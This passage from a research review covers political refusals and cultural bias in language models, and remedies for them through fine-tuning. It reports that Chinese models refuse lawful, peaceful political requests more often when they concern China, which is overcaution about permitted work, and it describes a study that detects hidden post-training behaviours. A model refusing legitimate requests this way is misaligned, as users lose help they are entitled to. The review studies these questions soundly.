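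Pan and Xu tested models from 2023 and early 2025. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including newer ones such as Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5. They wrote lawful, peaceful political requests and changed only the names of the cities and the government, so that the same request concerned China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the purpose was to support the government.

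State media in the corpus does not easily explain that last result, because text that praises the government should make a model more willing to help the government's supporters. The result fits earlier research, which found that Chinese censors target collective action more than criticism. The team did not identify the training stage responsible. It also counted blocks by a platform's filter as refusals, so some refusals may involve neither the corpus nor post-training. A broad comparison of Chinese and American models was inconclusive. The Chinese models' extra refusals were 18 percentage points more concentrated in political requests, but that difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when the team left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

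*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) provides more direct evidence about what each training stage contributes. The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to reproduce the finished version's internal activity on harmless text. The two versions then matched well on most subjects but remained far apart on politically sensitive Chinese ones. A pair of Llama 2 models showed no such gap. This suggests that Qwen's sensitivity to these subjects came from post-training, although it could be a side effect that Alibaba didn't intend.

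Chinese regulators also enforce their rules on training data and answers. Pan and Xu quote an official account of a 2025 campaign in which BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources" and other companies improved their content filters. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had completed the required registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

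### Training on survey answers

Most attempts to correct a model's cultural lean measure how well it predicts people's survey answers, not whether its own advice changes.

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, asked three models to answer as members of 63 groups from China, Slovakia and the United States, such as American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education. The question was how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. The distance between the model's answers and the real ones was

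distance = (|F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F₉ − G₉|) / 9

where Fₖ is the share of people who answered k or lower and Gₖ is the same share for the model. A distance of 0 is a perfect match. At the start, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B had its worst results with Chinese groups, at 0.44, because it gave fairly religious answers for a largely secular population.

For two of the models, the researchers took the five groups with the worst match and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to other, non-religious survey questions. The table shows the change in distance, so negative numbers are improvements:

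| Groups | Bielik (Polish), trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five used in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

The training seems to have pushed Bielik's answers upwards for everyone, which made them more accurate for religious Americans and Slovaks and less accurate for secular Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele think instead that Bielik learned American patterns that carried over to religion, but then its answers for the other American groups should have improved too, and on average they didn't. The training changed Bielik's survey answers rather than its values. It took under 15 minutes, but the study tested only this one survey question and no other abilities.

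The language of the training text may matter less than its content. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an experiment by Jinnai in which English text with Japanese moral norms worked better than Japanese text with Western ones.

### Cultural examples, tags and varied vocabulary

Sahu and colleagues tried two remedies on small models (3.35 billion parameters) from the Tiny Aya family. First, they trained a finished model further on only the roughly 475,000 culturally tagged examples in a multilingual instruction dataset. Second, they trained the base model on the full dataset, with and without tags attached to the prompts and answers. In the tagged version, they left the tags off half of the prompts so that the model would learn to supply them itself.

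| Test | Finished model | Change after cultural examples | Base model trained without tags | Change with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms (NormAd) | 70.8 | +0.2 | 65.4 | +8.0 |
| Everyday life (BLEnD) | 32.8 | −0.8 | 30.0 | −1.0 |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 67.0 | 0.0 | 41.3 | +6.0 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 60.1 | −5.0 | 55.1 | 0.0 |
| General knowledge (Global MMLU) | 53.5 | −1.6 | 44.9 | +2.3 |

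The cultural examples lowered the mathematics score by 5 points and brought almost no cultural benefit. The tags worked much better and did not lower the mathematics score. But the tagged model scored 47.3 on stereotypes, far below the finished model's 67.0, and knowledge of everyday life fell slightly. The tags also covered subject, task, place and language, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the cultural tags. NormAd tests knowledge of what behaviour is acceptable in a given country rather than the values a model expresses.

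A third approach is to choose training examples by linguistic features, such as vocabulary, repetition and similarity of meaning, rather than by subject. In *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured such features in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese datasets and trained 160 models. They combined the features into three main dimensions for each language, then compared these with the models' results on tests of cultural knowledge, values and norms. Many of the correlations were strong, but the dimension that mattered varied between models. With only 9 to 13 datasets per language and many tests, some of the correlations were probably due to chance.

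A controlled test, in Arabic only, was more informative. The team trained Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on subsets of about 2,000 examples that were high or low on one dimension, and compared them with models trained on random subsets of the same size. Subsets with a richer vocabulary beat random ones for all three models. Selecting for similarity of meaning or surface variety often made results worse, and Mistral did better when trained on examples that scored low for similarity of meaning. The published comparison averages the tests of knowledge, values and norms, so the gain from richer vocabulary could come entirely from the knowledge tests. The team ran only cultural tests, so it would not have detected a loss in mathematics like Tiny Aya's.
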